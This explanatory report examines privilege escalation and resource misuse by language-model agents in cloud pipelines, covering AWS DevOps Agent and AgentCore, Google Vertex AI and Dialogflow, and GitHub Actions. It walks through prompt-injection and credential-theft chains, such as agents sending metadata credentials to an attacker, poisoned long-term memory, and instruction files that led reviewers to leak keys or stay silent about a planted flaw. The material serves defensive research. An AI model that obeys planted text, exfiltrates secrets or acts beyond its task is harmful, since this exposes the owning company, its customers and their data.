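# Security of language model agents in cloud orchestration pipelines: privilege escalation and resource misuse

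## How language model agents act in cloud pipelines, and on whose permissions

A language model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a tool, runs it and reads the result until it determines that the task is done. Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider run much of their work through orchestration pipelines, which are automated sequences of steps that build and deploy software, add or remove machines, and repair faults. Agents now take over some of these steps. To do this, they need permission to read and change things in the company's cloud account, and their work adds charges to that account.

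With or without an attacker, an agent may use permissions that its task does not require or that the person asking does not hold, which is privilege escalation. It may also spend money or use computing capacity without approval, which is resource misuse.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) made one such agent, the AWS DevOps Agent, generally available in March 2026. According to AWS (2026), it investigates faults on its own by comparing monitoring data, source code and records of recent deployments. It is the worked example below because AWS documents in some detail which identity it acts under.

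### Roles, policies and temporary credentials

A cloud provider decides what a program may do based on the identity the program acts under. On AWS that identity is usually a role. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity that any person or program that needs it can take on with the owner's permission, rather than one that belongs to a single person. A role has no password or permanent key. Whoever takes it on receives temporary credentials, which let them act as the role until the credentials expire. A policy attached to the role lists the actions it permits and the resources they apply to, and AWS evaluates the policies when a request comes in. AWS doesn't consider the reason for the request in that check, so it treats a deletion the owner wanted the same as one a stranger persuaded the agent to make.

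Programs on a cloud machine commonly get their credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that only software on that machine can reach. The service provides temporary credentials for whatever role the owner has attached to the machine, and AWS replaces them frequently, so developers don't have to write lasting passwords into their code. AWS's software development kits can fetch these credentials as part of their default behaviour, according to AWS's *IMDS credential provider*. If an agent writes and runs its own code on the machine, that code can get the same credentials and act as the role unless something blocks the address. The traditional precaution is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs.

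### One incident, from alert to repair

Suppose a shop's payment application loses its route to the internet at night. The shop's monitoring system sends the DevOps Agent an alert, cryptographically signed to show where it came from. The agent starts investigating before any person has asked it to. The shop pays AWS $0.0083 for each second the agent works, or about four dollars for an eight-minute investigation.

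To find the cause, the agent reads logs and network settings under a role that the shop's administrator created for it in the main account. If the fault may lie in another of the shop's accounts, the agent assumes another role there. AWS advises customers to give these roles read-only permissions. Each log query adds to the shop's bill at the logging service's rates. Last week's network change is recorded in a ticket outside AWS, in a service such as ServiceNow, where AWS roles grant no access. To read it, the agent uses a login token that an administrator registered once for the whole account. The agent has now acted under at least two identities, neither of which belongs to the engineer who wrote the ticket.

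Until August 2026 the agent could only recommend repairs in writing, because its built-in tools could change nothing beyond opening tickets and support cases. On 25 August AWS allowed it to make changes, and Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature that week on two staged faults. The customer registers a separate role for changes, which AWS calls a "ceiling". When the agent proposes a change, a human operator has to approve it, and the agent then receives temporary credentials with an extra policy attached for that session. The session can do only what both the role's policy and the session policy allow, which is the approved operation on the approved resource. In Takayama's test the agent restored a missing network route this way and the application recovered. The other repair, a firewall rule for a database,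 failed because AWS had not put the operation on its list of supported actions, even though the role permitted it.

The agent's maximum permissions can far exceed what any single task needs. The first version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made policy for this role, permitted ten named changes in June, such as modifying a database or updating a group of machines. The 19 August version permits every action on every resource, except in nine services that manage identities, accounts and credentials, where it permits only eight actions, all of which retrieve information. Keeping the agent to what a task needs therefore depends largely on narrowing its permissions later. AWS also has the agent refuse some operations even if the operator approves them. It will not delete resources, and it will not give a role to a new machine, because the machine could then do things the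 agent could not. Takayama's run was a demonstration with a cooperative operator, and nobody tried to get around the narrowed permissions.

Microsoft handles the same step differently. Its Azure SRE Agent has a standing identity with either read access or a wider "privileged" level. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that if this identity lacks the permission for a repair, the agent asks an administrator to let it use theirs for that one operation. *Run modes* describes a separate setting that determines whether the agent asks for approval before acting. Approval and permissions can therefore come from different sources. In the incident described in Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, a manager reviews and approves the fix, and the agent may then carry it out with its own rights rather than the manager's.

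### Why a log line can work as an order

The agent's language model receives its standing instructions, the alert, the log lines and the ticket as one sequence of text, which it uses to produce the next tool call. The tool's output is added to the sequence and can influence the model's next choice. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, adds that agents increasingly keep a memory between sessions, so a sentence planted once may still affect an agent after the task has ended.

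Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. An attacker places text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The text can be in a ticket, a label on a cloud resource, the description of a third-party tool, or a log. An attacker may not need any access to get text into a log, because web servers routinely record what visitors send them.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that comparing the two attacks misleads people. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers closed this weakness with parameterised queries, which fix beforehand what is command and what is data, so the database never runs input as a command. He points out that a language model has no such separation,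 because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, wherever they came from. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to rank its instructions above the data, or by marking the data with tags. But he thinks these methods impose a distinction that the technology does not have, and that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely did.

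That is an unproven judgement about present models, but AWS's division of duties is consistent with it. AWS reports that the agent's models come with classifiers that detect and block injections, yet it still makes customers responsible for connecting only data sources they trust, which is hard to do with the logs of a public website.

### Hardy's compiler

Programs that act for more than one party caused security problems long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called "a nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in its own system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing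 records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy then considers the obvious repairs, and each fails. The compiler could refuse file names outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file there, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever another appeared. The code had been correct until Tymshare added the licence. In Hardy's view, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given write.

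Tymshare first added a way to "switch hats" between the two authorities. But some programs soon needed more than two, and file access was not the only kind of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the output file. The user could pass a capability for the billing file only if they already had one.

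An agent on a broad role is in the compiler's position, except that text from outside can influence which action the agent takes. Tymshare's user could supply only a file name. The compiler's code determined what to do with that name, and its programmers knew which write served the user and which served the company, but they had no way to express it. Capabilities would still limit the damage an agent could do, since an agent without one for the billing file cannot write to it. But an agent that holds two capabilities for good reasons can still use the wrong one, because the model chooses between them after reading text that may be misleading it. David C similarly argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", and its owners can only reduce the risk and the damage.

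The agent is also likely to hold more permissions than the compiler did. Hartman notes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that one agent may have access to a cloud account, a code repository, email and a ticketing system, with each grant modest by itself, and that the access it needs changes from task to task. Hartman uses this to argue for a credential broker he designed, but the observation doesn't depend on that proposal.

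David C relays a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the shop's agent would lose its permission to repair the network as soon as it read a log containing a stranger's text, because strangers don't have that permission.

### What counts as escalation and misuse

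In ordinary computing, privilege escalation mostly means exploiting a bug to obtain rights the system never granted. An agent seldom needs a bug because its role already permits the calls it makes, so the term has two other senses here.

The first definition compares the agent's actions with its task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines *T_q* as the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a user's request *q*. The agent has escalated if it takes any action outside *T_q*. Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents. Their arguments count too, so restarting the wrong server is escalation even when the task was to restart a server. The definition is exact but, as Ji and colleagues concede, hard to apply, because often nobody knows *T_q* in advance. For example, the shop's agent could not have known which log it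 needed until it had read a few.

The second sense compares what the agent does with what the person asking is allowed to do. Podala Narasimha describes it as the agent acting with its own broad account instead of the requesting user's authority, as in Hardy's case. An action can easily fit one sense and not the other. If a junior developer with no rights over the production database asks the agent to restart it, and the agent does only that, it stays within the task but exceeds the developer's authority. If an administrator asks for a summary of last night's errors and the agent also changes a network route, which the administrator was allowed to change but didn't ask it to, the agent exceeds only the task.

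Resource misuse is the agent's use of metered computing, model calls or quotas beyond what their owner approved. It can occur without escalation in the second sense, because permissions usually specify kinds of action, not amounts. For example, Kubernetes's role system can permit an agent to change the number of running copies of a service, but Podala Narasimha points out that it cannot forbid setting that number to zero. Nor can it forbid a very large number, so restricting either requires another control. His example of misuse is a repair loop that restarts or resizes a service repeatedly until the quota or budget runs out. At AWS's listed rate, an agent working without a break would cost about $717 a day, before charges for anything it started or queried.

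Privilege escalation and resource misuse have the same three causes. An outsider can plant text that the agent obeys. A user with few rights can simply ask the agent for something those rights don't allow. Or the agent can go wrong by itself, through a mistaken diagnosis, an overeager repair or a loop that never settles. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes all three, along with hostile tool services, which mostly work by feeding the agent text. Ji and colleagues exclude the third cause by assuming that an agent escalates only when hostile input prompts it. This assumption keeps their problem manageable, but it limits what their results can show about operations work, where an agent can guess wrong without any adversary. The causes also call for different defences. Filtering out planted instructions doesn't stop a user from openly asking for something they have no right to. Checking the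 user's rights can stop that, but it doesn't help when an administrator's agent misreads a graph.

Specialists who accept all of this still disagree about where the controls belong. Some want to train the model to distinguish its principal's instructions from planted ones and to refuse what it should not do. Others assume that an attacker will eventually manipulate the model, so they confine the agent with isolated environments, closed networks and narrow roles. Others would check each action as it happens against a written policy and the origin of the data behind it, as Ji and colleagues' system SEAgent does. Still others would give the agent an identity that carries only the requester's authority, so that it can never do more than the requester could.

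## How agents on managed cloud platforms reach more than their task needs

Cloud providers offer managed platforms that let companies run agents without maintaining the underlying machines. The customer supplies the agent's program and instructions, and the provider supplies the computers, a memory that lasts between conversations and access to a language model. The agent calls other cloud services under an execution role, which the customer either provides or lets a setup tool create. If an outsider gains control of the agent, that role largely determines how much damage they can do.

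Several security firms have traced what particular permissions allow in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's managed platform for agents. One of them, BeyondTrust, describes four places where AgentCore runs code. The Runtime hosts the agent's own program. The Harness is a ready-made agent on top of the Runtime. The Code Interpreter runs code that an agent writes as it works, and the Custom Browser lets an agent operate websites. Each runs inside a microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates its programs from everything else on the same hardware. A metadata service inside the microVM provides temporary credentials for the execution role. The Runtime and the Harness must have an execution role, but a customer can create an interpreter or a browser without one.

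### The role that the starter toolkit created

Suppose the shop with the payment application also runs two agents on AgentCore. A public agent answers customers' questions about deliveries, and staff use an internal one to issue refunds. The public agent needs to load its own program, store and read its own conversations, and call a language model. It doesn't need to read staff conversations with the refund agent.

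AWS offered a starter toolkit that could deploy an agent with one command, which created a runtime, a memory store, an execution role and a repository for the agent's container image (the package of files the platform uses to start the agent). Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed an agent this way and read the policy that the toolkit had attached to the role. An agent could reasonably need most of the actions the policy allowed. But the toolkit had used a wildcard (an asterisk that matches every name) instead of listing specific resources, so the permissions extended across the account.

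The memory permissions let the agent read and add records in any AgentCore memory store in the account. These stores hold the current conversation and whatever an agent keeps for longer. With this role, the shop's public agent could read the refund agent's conversations with staff or add false entries to them.

A second group of permissions let the agent open a session in any code interpreter in the account, including those set up for other agents, and run code there.

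The permission to download container images applied to every repository in the account, including those unrelated to agents. Unit 42 considered this perhaps its most critical finding, because an image can contain source code, internal files and proprietary algorithms. Finally, the role could invoke any agent on the Runtime, so the public agent could send requests to the refund agent.

Unit 42 called the combination "Agent God Mode". Its researcher Ori Hadad published the findings on 8 April 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*. SecureW2 classes them as a failure of authorization design rather than a bug that one patch could remove. AWS told Unit 42 that nobody should use these automatic roles in production. Unit 42 does not estimate how many customers used them in production.

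### How an image gave away a memory

Even with the memory permission, an attacker could not read another agent's memory without its identifier, which ends in a string of random-looking characters. Unit 42 describes the obscurity of this identifier as the main barrier to poisoning another agent's memory. An administrator who reviewed the permission alone might have accepted it for that reason.

The image permission provided a way to get the memory identifier. Unit 42 used the first agent's role to log in to the image registry and download a second agent's image, which contained a file listing environment settings, including the identifier. The memory permission already covered that store, so an attacker with the identifier could copy or alter the target's conversation history.

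The image permission alone would have exposed the second agent's code but not its conversations. The memory permission alone would have been hard to use because, although the wildcard on AgentCore had already granted it, the first agent would still have needed the memory's identifier. That identifier was in effect a password, but nobody had protected it like one. Developers write identifiers into settings and logs because programs need them to find things. Hardy's capabilities avoid this problem by making the reference itself the permission, so that a system has to guard it.

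A developer could keep the identifier out of the image, but this would have blocked only one way to find it. Zenity Labs, another security research group, later found that AgentCore's default role could also list log groups, the named collections in which AWS keeps logs. That list revealed the agents and memory identifiers for a whole region.

The security company Mitigant has turned Unit 42's chain into a repeatable exercise. *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes a malicious agent with the toolkit's wildcard role and a victim agent in the same account. The exercise tests what the role's permissions allow, but it cannot show how common those permissions are, because Mitigant itself attached the role.

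### Borrowing a stronger role

An agent may also reach resources that its own role does not grant access to. A code interpreter can have its own role, and the code it runs has that role's permissions, no matter which agent sent the code. Unit 42 calls this indirect privilege escalation.

Suppose the shop has an interpreter for financial analysis whose role can read the sales records. The public agent's role cannot read them, but it can invoke every interpreter. An attacker who controls the public agent can list the interpreters and submit code to the financial one that fetches the records. AWS allows the request because it comes from the interpreter's role, which has permission to read them. Someone auditing the public agent's policy would find permission to invoke interpreters, but none to read sales records.

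An audit therefore has to follow these links. A program running under one role can do whatever that role permits directly, plus everything a program could do under any other role in which it can run code of its choice. If it can invoke a code interpreter that can invoke a second one, it gains the permissions of both. A role with modest direct permissions can become as powerful as the most privileged interpreter in the account if it has one broad permission to invoke interpreters.

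Permission to invoke other agents can lead to a similar escalation, but less reliably. An interpreter runs the code it receives, whereas a second agent's model selects which tools to call in response to a request, so the first agent can't be sure of getting the action it requests. This is another case of the confused deputy, with the first agent in the place of the user in Hardy's example. The refund agent might be easy to manipulate because its developers expected requests only from staff. Unit 42 shows the permissions that would allow escalation through the interpreter or a second agent, but does not report completing an attack through either.

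### From one chat to every agent in the region

Unit 42's chain starts with an agent that an attacker already controls, whereas AgentCorruption, an attack Zenity Labs published on 8 October 2026, starts with an ordinary conversation. The researchers built a simple agent on AgentCore with a standard tool for making web requests (Cornelißen, 2026, *AgentCorruption*). In the chat, they asked it to fetch its credentials from the metadata service and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. A tool for running shell commands worked just as well. Zenity concluded that the weakness was in the platform, because anything able to send traffic out of the microVM could reach the metadata service.

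The experiment needed no instruction hidden in a document, because the user asked openly. But it depended on the agent having a general-purpose tool. An agent that could only look up delivery dates in one database could not have made the request, and a different model might have refused it.

The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, on the researchers' own computer. The researchers could call AWS services directly from there, so the attack no longer depended on the agent's model or its developer's instructions. Their access depended on the role that AgentCore had attached by default.

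Much of what this role permitted matches Unit 42's list. The researchers downloaded the images of all the agents in the region, including their source code. They invoked internal agents not meant for the public. They read private conversations by listing the users of a memory store, then each user's sessions, then the events in each session. The role also let them fetch API keys (passwords that programs use) and login secrets for services connected to the agents. Unit 42's account does not include that permission, which could give an attacker access to services outside AWS.

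Stolen credentials expire within hours, but the researchers made the attack last longer by writing instructions into other agents' long-term memory. These instructions were to check a web address under the attacker's control before every answer and follow what was there. Users would go on talking to what looked like the company's own agent. To end the attack, the owner would have to find and remove the instructions as well as replace the credentials.

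According to Zenity's headline, the reach extended to all AgentCore agents within an AWS account and region. The default role set that boundary. Cornelißen explains that if the public agent had used a separate role covering only its own resources, the same theft would have affected only that agent.

AWS, which disputes that this was a vulnerability, changed both halves of the chain during 2026. SC Media traces the first half to an old version of the metadata service, which returns credentials in response to a simple web request. Since February, AgentCore has used only the newer version, which requires a program to first obtain a session token through a different kind of request. This blocks tools that can only fetch pages, but code inside the microVM that can make both requests can still get credentials. BeyondTrust read credentials through the newer version in tests, including one in May.

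The second change probably matters more, because an attacker who steals the default role's credentials now gets much less, however they steal them. When Zenity checked on 29 September, the role could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS's Secrets Manager.

### Taking a role without persuading the agent

Some people and programs can obtain an agent's role without interacting with the agent. They start with an identity in the company's cloud account, either their own or stolen, such as a junior developer's login or a build script's role. They can then use AgentCore's own permissions to get a stronger role.

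Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* describes how this works with AgentCore's code interpreters, which Sonrai examined after AWS released a preview in July 2025. AWS supplies a standard interpreter that has no credentials. Customers can also create a custom interpreter with an execution role, for example to let its code read files in storage. AWS presents interpreters as tools for agents, but any identity with permission to invoke one can submit code to it directly, and that code runs under the interpreter's role.

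Normally, a person can take on an AWS role only if the role's trust policy lists them as allowed to use it. For an interpreter's role, the policy only has to list AgentCore. Anyone with permission to invoke the interpreter can then use the role almost as if the policy listed them, although the administrator who granted that permission may have thought of it as permission to use a tool. AgentCore's restricted "Sandbox" network setting limited this only partly, because it still allowed some storage operations.

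BeyondTrust extended the finding to all four places where AgentCore runs code. For the Runtime and the Harness, it needed one permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand. This permission lets a caller run a shell command with full administrator rights inside the microVM, alongside the agent's process, without going through the model. The command can request the role's credentials from the metadata service and return them to the caller. With a Custom Browser, the attacker controls the browser remotely and uses it to collect the credentials from inside.

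In each place, an attacker can use an existing resource or create a new one. Using an existing resource requires fewer permissions, but the attacker has to know its identifier and gets only the role already attached to it. Creating one also requires AWS's PassRole permission, which lets a user assign a role to a service, but the attacker can then choose any role whose trust policy allows AgentCore to assume it. PassRole is a long-standing problem in AWS accounts, and BeyondTrust attributes most accidental escalation paths to administrators who grant it too widely.

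These routes have limits. A runtime that checks callers with web tokens rather than AWS permissions rejects the direct command. An interpreter or browser without a role has no credentials to steal. Someone whose job includes rewriting an agent's program can already make it use its role however they like, so the extra permission changes little for them.

The command permission matters more for people who are only supposed to use agents or look after part of the platform. AWS's ready-made policy BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess includes it, as does any policy that grants all AgentCore actions with a wildcard. An administrator who grants "full access to AgentCore" may not realise that this includes the use of the agents' roles, which can reach databases and storage outside AgentCore.

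The owner may also miss the theft. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's account activity log, records when someone creates an AgentCore resource but not when someone runs a command or code in it. Owners can pay to have these runs recorded. The added records identify the caller and the target but not the command. The Runtime and the Harness automatically save the text of commands in a separate log. An interpreter saves submitted code only if the customer sets up logging, and for browsers AWS records session details but not what happened in the session. Sonrai therefore compares invoking a privileged interpreter to assuming a role without leaving a record by default.

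When Sonrai wrote, AgentCore also lacked resource policies, which let an owner specify on the resource itself who may use it. The remaining central control was an organisation-wide rule, which the developer who creates an interpreter usually has no authority to write.

### Two flaws in the development kit

All of these routes use permissions as AWS built them. BeyondTrust also found two programming errors in a Python software kit that developers use to connect their programs to AgentCore. The kit's helper for installing software packages in a code interpreter built the installation command from the package name, so an attacker could add their own command by including it in the name.

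According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first of the two flaws, CVE-2026-12530, affected versions 1.1.3 to 1.6.0, which checked package names against an incomplete list of forbidden characters. AWS replaced the list with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1, but BeyondTrust got past that rule too, using the notation for a package's optional extras. This second flaw, CVE-2026-16796, affects every version before 1.18.1, where AWS fixed it. AWS rated each flaw 7.3 out of 10 on version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual severity scale, and 8.4 on version 4.0.

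An attacker could obtain credentials only if the developer was using a vulnerable version, text the attacker influenced reached the installation helper, and the interpreter was a custom one with an execution role. The second condition is easy to meet in an orchestration pipeline. For example, an agent that tests an outside contributor's code may install packages from a list the contributor wrote. BeyondTrust also mentions package names that users type or that an agent picks up from untrusted content. AWS advises developers never to pass package names from a model to the helper.

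This is the kind of injection that David C contrasts with prompt injection. The helper mixed data with commands. Programmers know how to keep the two separate, although AWS needed two attempts to do it. No comparable fix exists for the model that passes the package name along.

In BeyondTrust's tests, the attacker's code ran inside the interpreter's microVM and did not break out into the host machine or other sessions. But the role's credentials were available inside the microVM, and AWS accepts them from elsewhere. The attacker could therefore read whatever the role could read, whether that was one storage folder or every database in the account. BeyondTrust adds that the attacker's calls could look like the application's normal activity in AWS's logs.

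### Google's defaults and a shared environment

Broad default permissions exist outside AWS too. Unit 42 also studied Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems, which can host agents. Google Cloud groups a customer's resources into projects, and Vertex AI acts in a project through a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages. Unit 42 took over one service agent and used its default permissions.

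Those permissions gave Unit 42 privileged access to data in the customer's project, as well as access to restricted container images and source code in a project belonging to Google's own infrastructure. The access to Google's project goes further than the AgentCore findings, where the researchers stayed within the customer's account. A customer could not have contained all of the exposure by securing their own project. Google responded by documenting more explicitly how Vertex AI uses these identities.

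Varonis (2026), a data security company, found a second Google case, which it named Rogue Agent, in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-support chatbots. Developers can add Code Blocks, short pieces of Python, to the instructions that guide a conversation. An attacker needed only one permission on one chatbot, the editing permission dialogflow.playbooks.update, to insert malicious code that stayed in place. The code could copy customers' conversations without their knowledge and use the chatbot for phishing, for instance by asking for a password in the name of the company whose chatbot it was.

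The code could reach other chatbots because all the chatbots in a project that used Code Blocks shared one execution environment, according to Varonis's account in SecurityWeek. Google managed that environment, and customers could not control it. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that an attacker could in some cases interfere with other chatbots in the same project. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack never involved deceiving a model.

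On AgentCore, each agent had its own microVM, but the excessive role let an attacker reach beyond it. Dialogflow CX lacked that separation. Even if an administrator had followed least privilege and let each developer edit only one chatbot, a dishonest developer could still have affected the other chatbots. An agent's role therefore limits the damage only if the platform keeps the agents apart.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes another flaw in Dialogflow CX with a more familiar cause, a missing authorization check in the function that imports a chatbot's instructions. A signed-in user with certain roles could import a malicious file and gain further privileges, possibly over the whole project. Google fixed this in March 2026, four months before Varonis published its separate finding.

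Public research on Microsoft's Azure does not appear to include a case quite like these. The Microsoft attacks that The Hacker News mentions alongside Rogue Agent depend instead on deceiving the model, so they show little about which permissions Azure gives a hosted agent by default. Varonis's Reprompt and SearchLeak attacks stole data from Microsoft's assistant Copilot after a single click, and Microsoft researchers used a prompt injection to run code in Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents. The lack of a published case is weak evidence that Azure's defaults are narrower, since researchers may have spent less time on them.

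| Case | Starting point | Permission that mattered | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore starter toolkit (Unit 42) | Control of one agent | Download any image, then read or write any memory | Code and memory of other AgentCore agents in the account |
| AgentCorruption (Cornelißen) | A chat with one public agent | The default role's access to resources across the region | All AgentCore agents in the same account and region, and stored keys |
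| AgentCore Runtime and Harness (BeyondTrust) | An identity in the cloud account | Run a command inside the microVM | Everything the agent's execution role permits |
| Custom code interpreter (Sonrai Security) | An identity in the cloud account | Invoke the interpreter | Everything the interpreter's role permits |
| AgentCore kit flaws (Infosecurity Magazine) | Influence over a package name | The role attached to the interpreter | Everything the interpreter's role permits |
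| Vertex AI (Unit 42) | Control of one service agent | Google's default permissions | Customer data, and restricted images and code in a Google project |
| Dialogflow CX (Varonis) | Edit access to one chatbot | Update its instructions and code | That chatbot's conversations and, in some cases, other chatbots in the project |

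## How outsiders' text steers agents in software build and operations pipelines

Most of the attacks on managed platforms began with a chat, a captured agent or an identity in the company's cloud account. Agents in software pipelines are often easier to reach, because a stranger can post a bug report on a public code repository or send a website a faulty request that ends up in its logs. The agent that reads this text has permissions that the stranger lacks.

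### A stranger's bug report in a privileged workflow

GitHub hosts code repositories and runs an automation service called GitHub Actions. A repository's maintainers write workflows, which list the steps to run after an event such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). GitHub runs these steps on a machine called a runner and gives the workflow a token for acting on the repository. Maintainers can also supply secrets, such as the key for a model provider's service.

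Suppose the shop publishes part of its payment application as open source and uses an agent to sort incoming issues. The workflow copies each issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, next to the shop's instructions. Anyone with a GitHub account can therefore write part of the prompt for the agent, which holds the shop's token.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, distinguish two ways an outsider's text can cause harm. In the "prompt-to-agent" pattern, the agent does what the outsider wants, for example by running a command. In the "prompt-to-script" pattern, the model returns text and a later step in the workflow acts on it. They found both in OpenAI's repository for its coding agent, Codex. A workflow that any GitHub user could trigger asked Codex to choose labels for each new issue, and a script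 then applied whatever labels it returned. A wrong label does little harm, but a script can also use a model's answer to change code.

To find out how common this is, Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Each workflow used a ready-made component, called an action, that passes a prompt to a model or agent. Their analysis program traced outsiders' text through each workflow without running it. In 881 workflows, it found a path from that text to an agent's prompt or to a script that acted on a model's answer. A check on who could start the agent blocked the path in 362 of them. The program reported the other 519, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 496 were exploitable, just under 4% of the collection. Of those 496, 343 were previously unknown.

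Prompt-to-script cases were far more common than prompt-to-agent cases, at 419 to 103 (26 workflows had both). A workflow may therefore be vulnerable even if its maintainer gives the model no tools. Four existing scanners found at most 78 of the 496 cases, and none of the prompt-to-script cases, because they stopped tracing at the prompt.

Checks on who can start an agent seem to matter a great deal. Anthropic's claude-code-action, which has a built-in check, appeared in 5,212 workflows and accounted for 13 confirmed cases. The ai-inference action, which has none, appeared in 795 workflows and accounted for 393 cases. Developers use the two for different jobs, so the check may not explain the whole difference. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined offered such a check, and few maintainers added their own.

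The researchers formally reported 85 of the new cases and received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24. The study measures exposure, though, and some of these paths may be hard to exploit, for instance because a secret is missing. It doesn't establish how often a model would follow the stranger's text.

### What puts a credential within reach

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran such attacks on live workflows. They created their own temporary repositories, installed workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and submitted malicious issues and pull requests as an outsider would. They tested 23 combinations of eleven attacks and five workflows, and 15 succeeded with at least one model. They ran each attack five times per model, and all five runs had the same result.

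Whether an injection could reach a credential depended partly on which event triggered the workflow. GitHub's pull_request event starts a workflow on a pull request but withholds the repository's secrets if the change comes from an outsider's copy of the code. Another event, pull_request_target, makes the secrets available. The researchers could steal the key to Google's Gemini models only by switching Google's published workflow from pull_request to pull_request_target, which carries a security warning in Google's documentation. They made the switch because a fully automated review of outside contributions needs the key.

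The checkout step also mattered because it copies the code onto the runner before the agent starts and, by default, leaves the repository token in a settings file inside that copy. An agent that can read files can then read the token. Maintainers can prevent this by setting persist-credentials to false.

The attack also requires the agent to have tools that can read the token and send it out. Agents that review code usually post public comments, so an attacker can get the token out through a comment even if the sandbox blocks other outgoing connections. The researchers first tried three simpler ways to steal the token, which failed because of sandbox and network restrictions. They then found a copy that the checkout step had left behind.

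These details make the attacks hard to assess in a simulation. Isbarov and colleagues compared live results with three established simulated tests on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the combinations succeeded live. AgentDojo, the best of the three tests, missed ten of them, and the other two missed all fourteen. The simulated runner contained no leftover token, so an agent that obeyed the attacker found nothing to steal and the test counted it as safe.

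Newer models mostly did not follow instructions in the text of an issue or pull request. Stealing a token this way worked only against GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, in the Codex workflow. In Cline's workflow, which let anyone call the agent and did not restrict its tools, the same model listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply.

### Instructions that arrive with the code

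When coding agents start, they look for a file of project instructions, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent or AGENTS.md for OpenAI's. Maintainers use it to explain how the project works. But the checkout step copies the pull request's version of the project, so an outsider can add or rewrite this file. The agent then loads the outsider's instructions before it reviews the change that contains them.

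Seven of the nine models that Isbarov and colleagues tested followed malicious instructions in an instruction file, including several that had refused them in a pull request's description. For example, all three Gemini models refused to reveal the Gemini key when the request was in the description but revealed it when the request was in the instruction file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted, although older models from the same companies did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, complied, so using a newer model does not reliably solve the problem.

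An attacker can also use the instruction file to influence the agent's judgement without stealing anything. In one test, a pull request added a security module with a deliberate flaw, along with an instruction file claiming that a separate team reviewed that kind of code. Claude commented on other matters but did not report the flaw, though it did when the file was absent. Two of the instruction-file attacks also worked in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other code-hosting services.

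The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Agent can advise but not merge changes | 9 | 4 |
| Checkout step does not store the token | 6 | 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 |
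| Markdown (.md) files removed before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| No stored token, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| The previous two rows combined | 0 | 3 |

Restricting authors stopped every attack because every attacker in the test was an outsider. It also denies honest outsiders an automated review, and it does not protect against a malicious instruction file that someone has already merged. Removing Markdown files works only if the instructions are in Markdown, and Google's agent also loads custom commands from another file type, which the researchers did not test.

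Restricting tools stopped the thefts but did not stop any of the four attacks on the reviewer's judgement, because an agent can overlook a flaw without using a tool. Even if the agent cannot merge changes, its review can still mislead a human who reads it.

The researchers calculated that an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. They also told the providers about the attacks before publishing, so some of the workflows may have changed since.

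### Approvals that add up to a leak

In July 2026 Novee Security, a company that tests software by attacking it, described similar weaknesses in agents from the same three large providers. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Novee engineer Elad Meged tested the agents on the vendors' own repositories in default or recommended settings, and that Anthropic's workflow leaked secrets.

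Meged blames the software around the model more than the model. In his account, one check approves a command because it only reads data, and a later step publishes the command's output because that is the default. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they make a secret public. He says Anthropic fixed each hole he reported and paid him a bounty, and that he learned from each fix where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets without connecting to an outside server or writing anything.

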